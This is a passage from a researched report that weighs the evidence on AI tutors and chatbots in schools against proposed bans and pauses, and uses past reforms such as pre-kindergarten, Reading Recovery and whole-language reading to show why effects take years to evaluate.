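In the Turkish trial, pupils who used the tutoring version did no better or worse on tests than those who practised alone. These results do not support Fairplay's claim that pupils do worse on tests even when AI tutors withhold answers.

### Lessons led by a teacher

Trials in which a teacher runs the lesson have produced larger gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot with pupils in their first year of senior secondary school in Nigeria. In mid-2024, 800 pupils attended after-school English classes, where teachers led them through exchanges with the chatbot (Vota, 2025). The World Bank paper reports a gain of 0.31 SD after six weeks.

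That figure comes from a test that covered knowledge of AI and digital skills as well as English, as the researchers explain in a conference summary of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. Pupils who have spent six weeks using Copilot ought to know more about AI than pupils who have not. The classes also took place after school, so some of the gain may have come from extra teaching.

A larger trial, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), took place in 12 schools in Sierra Leone in autumn 2025. Google and its partner Fab AI enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over and randomly assigned half of the maths classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. For eight weeks, teachers used it in half of their maths lessons. They set the objectives, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. These classes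 finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the others.

Google makes the product, which is a reason for caution, although it hired an outside firm to write and administer the tests. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The gains went mainly to pupils who were already good at maths. If the trend Google reports is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 SD.

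Google equates the average gain over eight weeks with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent is so large because pupils in those countries typically progress little in a year. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* cites a World Bank estimate that they gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy over a school year.

The best British evidence comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a seven-week trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil's answer revealed a misconception, Eedi opened a text chat with a tutor. In some randomly chosen sessions, a human wrote the messages. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils then solved 66.2% of problems on new topics after the AI-drafted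 sessions, compared with 60.7% after sessions with human tutors alone.

LearnLM at least matched human tutors, which is a demanding standard. But the same pupils could have both AI and human sessions, so the trial cannot show what months of AI tutoring would do. The trial also tested the chatbot together with human tutors, so a school that bought the chatbot alone would not be getting what was tested. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, too, an adult directed what pupils did with the AI.

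### Optional help in American middle schools

Oreopoulos and Low tested something closer to what most districts buy, in a trial that ran over two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy, a maths practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which offers hints and questions but not answers. The pupils, in grades 6 to 8, were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which in most schools included other practice software.

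Pupils in grades with Khanmigo gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) over a school year on the district's standard maths test. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 SD.

There is little sign that the AI caused the gains. Earlier research on Khan Academy without a chatbot implies similar gains for the same hours of practice. Most pupils also ignored the tutor most of the time. Although 96% messaged it at least once, the typical pupil did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have since admitted that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned the site so that the tutor starts automatically.

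A companion trial better isolates the chatbot's effect. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 pupils in the same district one lesson on a maths practice program, with or without an AI tutor. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but needed fewer attempts to recover from a mistake. All the pupils took a short test a week later.

Walker and colleagues report no overall improvement with AI. The clearest gain was among pupils who had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. With AI, they scored about three percentage points higher on the test question that matched their first exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant. Oreopoulos told FutureEd, an education think-tank, that the results offer "at least some hints" that AI has value compared with no AI.

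More favourable results come from two studies of Coursemojo, an AI tool for reading and writing, in 25 American schools. Walker and colleagues report that sixth graders who used it scored higher on state tests. But they did not assign the tool at random, so schools that adopted it may have differed from the others in ways that also raised scores.

| Trial | Pupils | Length | Comparison | Result |
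|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 in Turkey, grades 9–11 | Four 90-minute sessions | Practice without AI | Plain chatbot: 17% lower on a later test. Tutoring version: no difference |
| De Simone and colleagues | 800 in Nigeria, first year of senior secondary | Six weeks | Pupils outside the programme | +0.31 SD |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 in the UK, aged 13–15 | Seven weeks | Human tutors alone | 66.2% of new-topic problems solved, against 60.7% |
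| Google | 1,763 in Sierra Leone, aged 13 or over | Eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.258 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Remedial pupils in 18 US schools, grades 6–8 | Two school years | Usual remedial maths | +0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Over 6,000 in the US, grades 6–8 | One lesson | Same software without AI | No overall gain after a week; about +3 points on one practised question |

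### Cognitive offloading

Supporters of bans fear cognitive offloading most, but researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from how long students spend on a problem, what they remember afterwards, and how they score without the tool. *SafeTutors* (2026) reports that research on older tutoring software had already linked poorer learning to offloading and to "hint abuse", in which pupils exploit the hints to get answers. Chatbots make this easier because they can produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

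The largest body of evidence on offloading comes from ALEKS, an online maths program. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose study appears in Walker's review, analysed 3.2 million records of students from grade 5 to university. Some ALEKS problems are text that students can easily paste into a chatbot, while others rely on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems. When they later did such problems under supervision, their odds of answering correctly had fallen by about 25% relative to their odds on the graph problems.

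The study is not a randomised trial, but its comparison between problem types rules out many other explanations, such as a general decline in maths after the pandemic. It also shows what students do when nobody has planned their use of AI. Rismanchian told FutureEd that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening "in writing, science, everything", but the maths records are not evidence about other subjects.

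In one trial on reading, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 pupils in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Pupils understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used only the chatbot. Yet they preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

Studies of writing mostly involve adults. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues asked 55 students and university staff to write essays. Afterwards, 83% of those who used ChatGPT could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. This does not necessarily mean they had lost any ability, because they had written little of the essay themselves. Barcaui's trial with 85 Brazilian undergraduates is more informative about learning. Those who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse than the others on a surprise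 test 45 days later.

Students can also learn more with a chatbot. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on knowledge tests taken without it, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, so this difference may have arisen because more diligent students chose tutoring.

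These studies measure how much a student learns from a particular task. None of them shows that AI weakens a child's general ability to think, so Fairplay's claim that it "erodes cognitive development" goes well beyond their findings.

### Narrow and wide use

Winthrop's distinction between "narrow" tools and "wide" chatbot use comes from a Brookings task force, which links wide use to emotional manipulation and reduced effort by students. The Turkish trial fits this distinction well, because the loss occurred with the plain chatbot, not the one that relied on teachers' guidance.

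Other trials fit it less well. Contractor and Reyes found gains with off-the-shelf AI. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 pupils in grades 7 to 9 either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with added prompts about motivation and study strategies. Both groups learned about the same amount. Cao and colleagues found that American college students learned more from a chatbot that explained the correct answer immediately than from one that began with encouragement and hints. Of these trials, this one bears most directly on Fairplay's complaint about tutors that withhold answers, but both groups used AI, so it does not show that such tutors are worse than no AI tutor.

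The most useful part of an AI product may be something other than the chat, such as how it chooses exercises. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese high-school pupils the same AI tutor for a five-month programming course. For some, software also chose each next exercise based on how they were working. On an exam without AI, these pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pupils who worked through the exercises in a fixed order.

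It therefore seems more useful to ask whether a pupil still has to do the thinking than whether a company designed the product for schools. The first question is harder for a district to answer, because the answer depends on the task and the teacher as well as the software.

Teachers can offload work to AI too. Sungu and colleagues gave 193 teachers in Turkey a chatbot for a semester, and the teachers used it mainly to produce teaching materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the pupils about the AI. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers. The bans in Norway, New York and Los Angeles allow teachers to use AI in this way.

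### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia is trying AI on a much larger scale through its national programme, AI Leap. Laura Kalda, the programme's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it had 20,000 pupils in its first year and reached 99% of upper secondary schools (Irish Examiner, *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). Its learning app, which asks pupils questions instead of giving them answers, opened to all of them in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. On these figures, fewer than one in five participating pupils used it weekly.

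The first-year results that Winthrop reports for Brookings come from surveys. Alongside the worrying answers about pupils who could not explain their work, 44% of teachers said the tool had helped them move from delivering knowledge towards teaching critical thinking. Pupils were less keen when asked whether they would recommend the tool. They gave it a net promoter score of minus 27.5, meaning detractors outnumbered enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points.

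These surveys had no comparison group, so they cannot show an effect on learning. People also judge their own learning badly. Pupils in Kreijkes's study preferred the method that taught them least, so even an enthusiastic survey response would have been weak evidence of learning.

The survey evidence for a ban has the same problem. *Should Schools Adopt AI Before the Evidence Is In?* (Wilson, 2026) cites a youth panel run by the research organisation RAND. Between May and December 2025, the share of panel members who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%, while the share using it for homework rose from 48% to 62%. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, 16% of children who use AI for homework had trouble starting or finishing assignments without it, compared with 28% of those who use it for homework daily. Daily use may have made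 these children dependent on AI, or children who already struggled may have turned to it more often.

AI Leap is running a trial of the app's effect on learning, with findings due later in 2026, according to Apolitical. Kalda said the programme would not approach primary schools yet because it was waiting for an impact study there.

### Children and periods that the studies miss

Only five of the 42 studies in Walker's review could have included children under 13: the one-lesson trial in Tennessee, the two Coursemojo studies, the ALEKS analysis and the German trial. None of the 42 covers pupils below grade 5 (about age 10). Most of the recent growth in research has come from universities, where students are adults and easier to recruit.

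The list draws mainly on preprints and stops at June 2026, so it omits the Khanmigo trial. It also omits the Nigerian trial and one in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, with 637 pupils aged 8 to 14. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* reports that after eight months, pupils with Rori had gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, while the others had gained 2.12. A quarter of the pupils had dropped out of the study by then, which makes the result less certain, but the trial is one of the very few with children as young as eight.

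The reading tutor Amira is not on the list either. Wilson quotes the education writer Michael Horn as saying it has "good efficacy studies behind it". Those studies may be missing because the review covers only generative AI. Oreopoulos and Low cite a less encouraging experiment with an adaptive literacy platform in American elementary schools. Pupils used the platform for only minutes a week. When the researchers assigned human tutors to encourage them, use went up but achievement did not.

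Long studies are just as scarce, partly because they take years to run. None of the 42 studies reports a programme that lasted more than a school year. One of the longest, a year-long trial with about 19,000 pupils in Brazil that predates ChatGPT, found that automated feedback improved their essays. The Khanmigo trial ran for two years, but the researchers assigned whole grades to the programme rather than individual children. Pupils could therefore enter or leave it when they moved up a grade, and the main estimates measure progress within each term or year.

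Walker and colleagues want more researchers to test students without the tool, but they do not count how many studies already have. Several of the trials described here included such a test, usually soon after the lesson. In the American studies with lasting gains, students took the follow-up test between three days and a week later. The longest delay the review mentions is 45 days, in Barcaui's study.

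Trials now under way will not fill the largest gap. Eedi's *Launched* announces a second British trial, with 1,525 pupils in years 8 to 10 over 12 weeks. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, lists an eight- or nine-week Gemini trial in India with pupils aged 13 to 15. Both involve pupils of roughly the ages researchers have already studied most.

### Which claims hold up

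The best-supported claim of harm is that teenagers and university students learn less from an exercise when they let a chatbot do it for them. The evidence covers maths, reading and writing, and the losses show up on tests taken from the end of the lesson to several weeks later. Støre's statement that uncritical use leads pupils to skip important steps is consistent with this evidence, but he used it to justify keeping AI from primary pupils, whom the studies hardly cover.

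The evidence of benefit is strongest for teenagers in lessons that a trained teacher plans around the AI, over six to eight weeks, though nobody has shown that the gains last. These results come from Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and Google notes that qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone. A school in Oslo or Los Angeles should not expect the same improvement.

The Khanmigo trial gives a rough idea of how much pupils in American middle schools would lose from a one-year ban. A pupil who would have used the program would miss at most a small gain, around 0.06 to 0.08 SD for the average pupil in the trial. The loss from removing the chatbot alone may be close to zero, since practice software without AI seems to produce about the same gain and New York's moratorium still permits it. This supports the premise that waiting does little harm, at least for optional maths tutors. The trial is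 weaker evidence about a tool that teachers build into their lessons, or about a struggling reader who has no good substitute.

The effects of AI tools on children under about 10 are still almost entirely unknown, and the case for banning the tools at that age still depends on inference from older students.

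## Why school reforms take years to evaluate

Researchers know little about AI's effects on young children, partly because they have not had time to study them. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, and children who were in first grade then are now in fifth. The time between adopting a reform and having sound evidence of its effects is called the evaluation lag. For the best-studied school reforms, this lag has been much longer than the one or two years for which officials and campaigners want to pause AI.

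### Where the time goes

Reforms take years to evaluate partly because teachers have to learn the new practice. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in MIT News' *On technology in schools, think evolution, not revolution* that teachers first use a new technology to do what they were already doing. Better practice takes coaching, mistakes and further attempts. A first-year study therefore measures a tool's effects while teachers are still learning to use it.

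Pupils then need to use the tool for long enough to be affected, and researchers have to wait for the outcome they care about. The wait is short if that outcome is a maths test at the end of term. If the worry is that children will never learn to write an argument, the relevant outcome may be an exam they take ten years later.

Analysis and publication add more time. A 2015 working paper on Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme met such hostility that its authors struggled to find a journal for it, and the final version came out only in 2018, according to Education Week (2018). Some delays are far longer. *Does Pre-K Give Kids a Lasting Edge?* (Heubeck and Vilcarino, 2026) reports "the latest study" of pre-kindergarten in Florida, which uses data collected between 2002 and 2007.

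Suppose a district gives an AI reading tutor to some randomly chosen first-grade classes in September 2026. The table allows researchers about nine months to produce a first paper on the one-year results and two and a half years for the school-leaving results, roughly as long as a London study described below took.

| Stage | One-year test results | School-leaving results |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers learn to use the tutor | Autumn 2026, with pupils already using it | Autumn 2026 |
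| Pupils use it | September 2026 to May 2027 | First grade, and perhaps later grades |
| Outcome appears | Tests in May 2027 | End of 12th grade, June 2038 |
| Researchers publish | Early 2028; journal version perhaps 2029 | Around the end of 2040 |

If the district gave teachers a practice year and tested the next year's first graders instead, each result would come a year later. Starting with ninth graders would bring the school-leaving results forward to June 2030, but would not show the effects on six-year-olds. Even the earliest of these results would come too late for the panel advising New York, which is due to report in April 2027.

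A district could reasonably act on the one-year results rather than wait until 2040, but the long-term effects may turn out to be the opposite.

### Early gains that turned into losses

Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme offers a year of full-day schooling to four-year-olds from low-income families. In 2009 and 2010, 79 oversubscribed sites allocated places by lottery. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children’s Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants, of whom 1,852 were offered a place and 1,138 were put on a waiting list.

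At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the researchers tested a subgroup of 1,076 children and found clear gains, especially in literacy. Most of the gains had vanished a year later. By third grade, children who had been offered a place scored 0.12 SD lower in maths than those on the waiting list. By sixth grade, they were 0.18 SD behind in maths and 0.13 SD behind in English. By then, 27% of them had broken a school rule or committed a more serious offence, compared with 23% of the children on the waiting list.

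These figures compare children who were offered a place with children on the waiting list. About a third of the waiting-list children got into the programme, and some of those with an offer did not attend. Allowing for this, Durkin and colleagues estimate that attending lowered sixth-grade maths scores by 0.33 SD, although an evaluator who had stopped after the first year would have reported a success.

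Nobody knows why the effect reversed. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told Heubeck and Vilcarino that classrooms with a lot of "negative control from teachers" and drilling in letters and numbers may do long-term harm. Later schooling may matter too. Among the 12% of children who went on to better schools and had better teachers, those who had attended pre-kindergarten were still ahead in third grade.

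Other pre-kindergarten programmes have had different results. The Florida study found that children from public pre-kindergarten did better in third grade than those from childcare centres or family childcare, but families chose the setting, so the children may have differed from the start. Boston also used a lottery, and by third grade there was no difference between children who got their first choice and those who missed it. However, 72% of those who missed it attended another of the city's pre-kindergartens. Durkin and colleagues also describe research on Head Start, the federal preschool programme, which compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986. Those who had attended did better as adults even though their advantage on tests had faded, so fading test scores do not settle whether a programme worked. A later analysis found mostly negative effects for more recent children.

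Reading Recovery followed a similar course to the Tennessee programme. It gives struggling first graders a daily half-hour one-to-one lesson with a specially trained teacher for 12 to 20 weeks. In *Reading Recovery* (2016), May, Sirinides and colleagues report a randomised trial with 6,888 pupils in more than 1,200 American schools. At the end of the lessons, pupils who had received them were 0.30 to 0.42 standard deviations ahead of the control group on a standard reading test, a large effect for a programme of this size.

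The Reading Recovery trial could not measure the long-term effect because the comparison pupils had the same lessons later in the year, as Sparks (2022) explains in *Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery's Long-Term Effects*. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils just above and just below the cut-off score that schools use to decide who gets the lessons. These pupils are much alike, so if their later results differ sharply, the lessons are the most likely cause.

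May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, obtained third-grade scores for 9,879 pupils and fourth-grade scores for 6,345. Pupils who had taken part in Reading Recovery scored 0.19 to 0.43 standard deviations below similar pupils who had not. The researchers first presented this finding in April 2022, more than ten years after the earliest lessons in the study.

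The long-term finding is weaker than the trial's. Sparks reports that the researchers could trace fewer than a quarter of the pupils to third grade and only 15% to fourth. Henry May, who led the work, thinks schools may have withdrawn other help from pupils who seemed to have caught up, which would mean the lessons themselves did no harm. The Reading Recovery Council of North America's *Response To Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery Through Third and Fourth Grade* points out that hardly any rival programme has been tested for as long.

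*The impact of Reading Recovery ten years after intervention* (Hurry and Fridkin, 2018), a London study, reached the opposite conclusion. It traced 222 of 239 children who had been among the weakest readers in their schools at age six, in 2005. At 16, when English pupils take their GCSE exams, 49% of those who had received Reading Recovery earned good grades in at least five subjects, including English and maths, compared with 23% of the comparison children. But the comparison children attended different schools, the programme was not randomly assigned, and the foundation that funded the study had also led the project that provided the lessons.

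It is hard to say which study is right, because the American design better isolates the programme's effect but the London researchers lost track of far fewer children. Pupils in both countries made clear gains at first, but no one could have predicted from those gains how they would be doing years later. Reading researchers rarely follow pupils for that long. Hurry and Fridkin cite a review of 71 reading programmes in which the average follow-up came only 11 months after the first test, by which time the average effect had fallen from 0.37 to 0.22 SD.

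### Reforms that looked better after five years

Early results can also understate a reform's benefits. In the 1990s, many American schools bought "comprehensive school reform" programmes, packages meant to change a whole school's teaching and organisation at once. In 2003, Borman, Hewes and colleagues, in *Comprehensive school reform and achievement*, combined 232 studies of 29 such programmes and found an average effect of 0.15 SD.

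Schools in their first year with a programme showed an effect of 0.17 SD, and those in their second to fourth years did no better. The effect was about 0.25 SD for schools in their fifth year, 0.39 SD for those in their seventh, and 0.50 SD for the few with data from years eight to 14. An evaluator in year three would have concluded that the reform had stalled.

This pattern does not prove that keeping a programme longer makes it more effective. Borman and colleagues compared different schools at different stages, and a school where a programme was failing had probably dropped it before year eight. Nearly half the results came from studies without a comparison group. In studies where outside evaluators used a comparison group, the average effect over all years was only 0.09 SD.

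A later study that followed schools for five years found a similar but less dramatic result. Education Week reported in 2007 that test gains did not differ overall between reforming schools and others. But between the third and fifth years, schools that had kept closely to their chosen programme improved faster than the comparison schools, possibly just because they were better run.

The federal government stopped funding comprehensive school reform in 2007, according to Borman's *The Past, Present, and Future of Comprehensive School Reform*. The programme's final official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Comprehensive School Reform Program Implementation and Outcomes* (Orland, Hoffman and Vaughn, 2010), came out three years later and covered schools that were taking part in 2002.

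### Why small effects need large trials

Most rigorously tested reforms make little difference to test scores. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 trials, involving 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by two public-interest funders in Britain and the United States. Both funders publish every result, including failures. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a randomly chosen pupil who received a programme would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the control group 51.7% of the time.

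Effects this small are hard to distinguish from chance. A random draw will almost always put a few more strong pupils in one group than the other. With *n* pupils in each group, this typically makes the average scores differ by √(2/*n*) SD. For groups of 200, that is 0.1 SD, which is larger than the average effect of a reform.

Researchers need roughly 16/*d*² pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d* by the usual statistical standard. An effect of 0.30 SD requires about 180 pupils per group. An effect a fifth of that size, 0.06 SD, requires 25 times as many, about 4,400.

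Trials often need more pupils than this, because researchers usually assign whole classes, and pupils who share a teacher tend to get similar scores. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes of 25, the number needed rises from about 9,000 pupils to about 30,000. Adjusting for pupils' earlier scores reduces that number, sometimes by a lot.

The median trial in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's sample had 2,386 pupils. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, so a trial that found the average effect of 0.06 SD was compatible with anything from a loss of 0.09 SD to a gain of 0.21 SD. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the trials uninformative, meaning the results fitted a useless programme about as well as a useful one.

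The Education Endowment Foundation, the British funder, disputes some of this. *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* points out that the foundation's trials usually compare a new programme with schools' normal practice, so finding no difference may mean that both worked equally well. This matters for AI tutors because a school that drops one will use something else.

The gain from Khanmigo in Tennessee's middle schools, 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, is therefore ordinary for a carefully tested reform. A pilot in a handful of schools would probably be too small to detect a gain or a loss of that size, so a district that runs one and finds no harm can't conclude that there is none. Larger trials take longer to organise and cost more, about £500,000 each for the British funder.

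### Reich's case for going slowly

Reich's argument about time goes further than the trial evidence. In *History warns us to beware of AI hype for schools*, he writes that he has never found a school system that adopted a new digital technology quickly and saw lasting benefits for its pupils. He says the first districts to encourage mobile phones in class did not prepare their pupils better than cautious districts did, and the first countries to connect their classrooms to the internet did not pull ahead in education or economic growth.

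Reich argues that a technology is only part of what has to change. Teachers need new methods, pupils new routines, and families ways to help, all of which take years to develop. Good methods also have to be discovered before anyone can train teachers in them. He expects sound evidence on teaching with AI to take "a decade or more", as it did with searching the web.

The lack of a clear early winner suggests that a school system loses little by letting others go first, which is what supporters of a pause need to show. It does not show that early adopters gained nothing, because a benefit of 0.06 SD would be almost invisible in a comparison between countries.

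But Reich wants schools to experiment with AI on a small scale, treating every policy as a guess, rather than ban it and wait. Pupils already have AI, so he thinks schools have to do something. He told Boryga (2025), in *How to Make Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School*, that nobody yet knows the best way to teach a child to use AI to develop as a writer. He suggests a "short design trial" with a few teachers or pupils. A science teacher, for example, could compare lab reports from 2022 with those of pupils who now get feedback from AI.

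Such comparisons are quick but crude. This year's class may be stronger or weaker than the class of 2022, and a chatbot may have written a student's polished report. The comparisons can help a teacher drop a bad idea within a term, but they cannot measure small or delayed effects.

The evaluation lag is also a problem for supporters of bans. If teachers develop good practice only by trying things, a ban that keeps them from trying AI tools also keeps them from learning to use them well. After a two-year ban, teachers could be no better prepared than when it began, and schools would still have the first part of the lag ahead of them.

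### Testing a product that keeps changing

By the time researchers publish a study of an AI tool, schools may no longer be able to use the version tested, a problem that researchers did not have with Reading Recovery. The Turkish trial used GPT-4 in autumn 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT that April and released GPT-5 in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a trial that used the company's newest model throughout the 2025–26 school year would have had to switch at least twice.

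The software around the model also changes. The finding that most pupils ignored Khanmigo may no longer hold after Khan Academy's redesign in 2026, the year the trial ended.

Ordinary reforms also change while they are being evaluated. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* notes that Tennessee passed a law to improve its pre-kindergartens in 2016, six years before the sixth-grade results came out. Supporters could therefore say that the poor results reflected an older version of the programme. But Tennessee's legislators chose those changes, whereas a school that licenses an AI tutor may not even know that the company has replaced the underlying model.

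Robert Carroll, the state assemblyman on New York's advisory panel, said in the NYC Mayor's Office announcement that schools should not be "experimenting on children with rapidly evolving technology". Rapid change is a fair reason to distrust a company's old trial results. It also makes a pause less likely to produce lasting answers, because the tools pupils use afterward will be newer than the ones researchers studied during the pause.

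However, researchers do not have to start again with every release. Some harms show up quickly, as they did in the Turkish trial and the English reading study. A team could repeat experiments like these on a new model within a term.

Early findings of harm deserve the same caution as early findings of benefit, which can later reverse. An early loss can fade, especially if teachers notice it and adjust. Nobody has measured whether the short-term losses add up over years of schooling.

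Findings about how pupils use a tool are likely to last longer than findings about a particular product. Pupils were extracting answers from tutoring software long before chatbots existed. A more capable model will not do much to change this, and may make it worse, since it can do more of the work for a pupil who lets it. An estimate that a particular tutor raises maths scores by 0.07 SD may be out of date within a year, because a better model might give clearer explanations or hold pupils' attention for longer.

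### Is a one- or two-year pause long enough?

Whether a two-year pause is long enough depends on what its supporters want to learn. Leonie Haimson's New York petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, cites growing evidence that AI can undermine "cognitive skills, creativity, critical thinking". If the fear is that children who start using AI young will never build these abilities, two years is much too short. First graders elsewhere who began using an AI tutor in September 2026 will take their third-grade tests in spring 2029, after a two-year pause has ended. They will not finish sixth grade, when the losses in Tennessee were largest, until 2032. Even the five-year pause that Fairplay's coalition wants would end before then.

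Haimson, who has complained about how long schools took to ban phones, can reply that this lag is why schools should act first. If sound evidence arrives only after a cohort has left school, waiting for it before restricting AI exposes that whole cohort to the risk. This is a good argument for starting a ban, but it will apply just as strongly when the ban is due to expire, because the long-term evidence will still be missing. The ban's supporters would then have to extend it, perhaps for a decade, or accept weaker evidence than they now demand.

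A year or two is enough for more modest aims. School boards can write policies in that time, which is the purpose of Smarick's proposed two-year pause. New York's promised review of classroom technology will cover prior research and evidence of "instructional impact", and much of that research already exists. Researchers can also run short trials with teenagers, including in the high-school pilots, and publish early results within two years.

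The case for a short pause is therefore clearer for older pupils, whose short-term results arrive soon enough to inform a decision, than for the young children whom New York and Norway restrict most. But older pupils also have less time to wait. In Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like*, a researcher with 25 years' experience of technology in schools finds New York's limits too restrictive overall but objects less to them in the youngest grades, where evidence that education technology works is limited and children have plenty else to learn. On that view, a long ban for six-year-olds is tolerable because they miss little, whether or not anyone learns much about AI in the meantime.

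## Curriculum changes adopted before they were tested

Andy Smarick, who wants a two-year pause on AI in schools, thinks schools have many times made the mistake of adopting methods before there was good evidence that they worked. He told the Defense of Freedom Institute that educators keep falling for ideas that promise a revolution, and that researchers find out about five years later that learning does not work that way. His examples include "whole language" reading lessons and open-plan classrooms. The New Math of the 1960s and the checklists that schools use to teach pupils to judge websites also seem to have been adopted without good evidence. England switched to phonics before the evidence was strong too, but that change turned out well.

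### Whole language in California

Whole language was both a philosophy and a method of teaching reading. Its supporters thought children would learn to read mainly by spending time with real stories and working out what they meant. Teachers would still explain phonics, the links between letters and sounds, but only when a word in a story required it. Supporters expected children taught this way to understand and enjoy books, which they thought drills and primers had prevented.

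Whole language first won wide acceptance in California. In 1987 the state built it into its English framework, which guides textbook choice and teaching. According to Diegmueller's *A War of Words* (1996), the only textbook series the state approved for kindergarten to 8th grade was based on whole language.

California had little evidence that the approach worked. *California Curriculum Policy in the 1990s* (Carlos and Kirst, 1997) reports that a lobbyist later complained that the state should have required scientific proof before trying it on every pupil. The state also had reason for doubt, because two years before the framework, *Becoming a Nation of Readers* (Anderson, Hiebert and colleagues) had included the systematic teaching of decoding skills alongside vocabulary and the enjoyment of stories. But officials could not have consulted most of the decisive trials, because researchers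 had not yet run them.

The change spread quickly, at least by teachers' own account. In a federal survey, 87% of California's teachers said they heavily emphasised the new approaches. Los Angeles scrapped a manual that told teachers when and how to teach each reading skill, and its replacement barely mentioned phonics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastin Vows Quick Action on School Reform* (1995). A member of the state's reading task force told Education Week (1995) that administrators in some schools had seized phonics books.

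The framework did not ask teachers to drop phonics. Education Week (1999) recounts that when a campaigner told Bill Honig, the state superintendent in 1987, that teachers no longer used phonics, he replied, "We never told them to do that." But many teachers believed that the state had forbidden them to teach skills. Others took no notice and kept teaching letter sounds, so "whole language" meant different things in different classrooms.

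In September 1993, national test results placed California near the bottom of the states in reading. The next results, in spring 1995, showed 59% of its fourth graders reading below the basic level, compared with 44% nationally. State officials admitted to "an honest mistake". That October, the legislature passed laws requiring textbooks to include systematic phonics, spelling and computation. The official reversal had taken eight years, and Marion Joseph, a former member of the state school board, had spent seven of them asking the state to reconsider.

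### Did the framework cause the low scores?

The evidence against the framework is weaker than the political reaction suggests, although many Californians blamed it for the low scores. The national tests first published state results in 1992, as a commentator pointed out in Education Week, so nobody could compare California's scores with those from before 1987. Mora argues in *The Reading Wars in California* that the low scorers were mostly children still learning English, and that the framework did recommend phonics up to second grade.

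Immigration cannot be the whole explanation, because white fourth graders' scores fell by seven points between 1992 and 1994. In Los Angeles, reading scores among English-speaking first graders fell by more than 13% in the five years after the district adopted its new guide. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, and school budgets were also falling.

California's later record is another reason for doubt. *Lessons from California's Early Literacy Policies* (Novicoff, 2026) reports that the state has scored below the national average in every year of the test, including the three decades since it returned to phonics. The framework may well have made a bad situation worse, but California could never find out by how much, because it introduced the framework everywhere at once and had no earlier scores for comparison.

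The state reversed course in much the same way. Education Week (1997) reported that lawmakers provided an extra $152 million for purchases in the 1996–97 budget. In the same period, they paid to cut early-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20. If reading had then improved, nobody could have said whether phonics or smaller classes had caused it.

### The National Reading Panel

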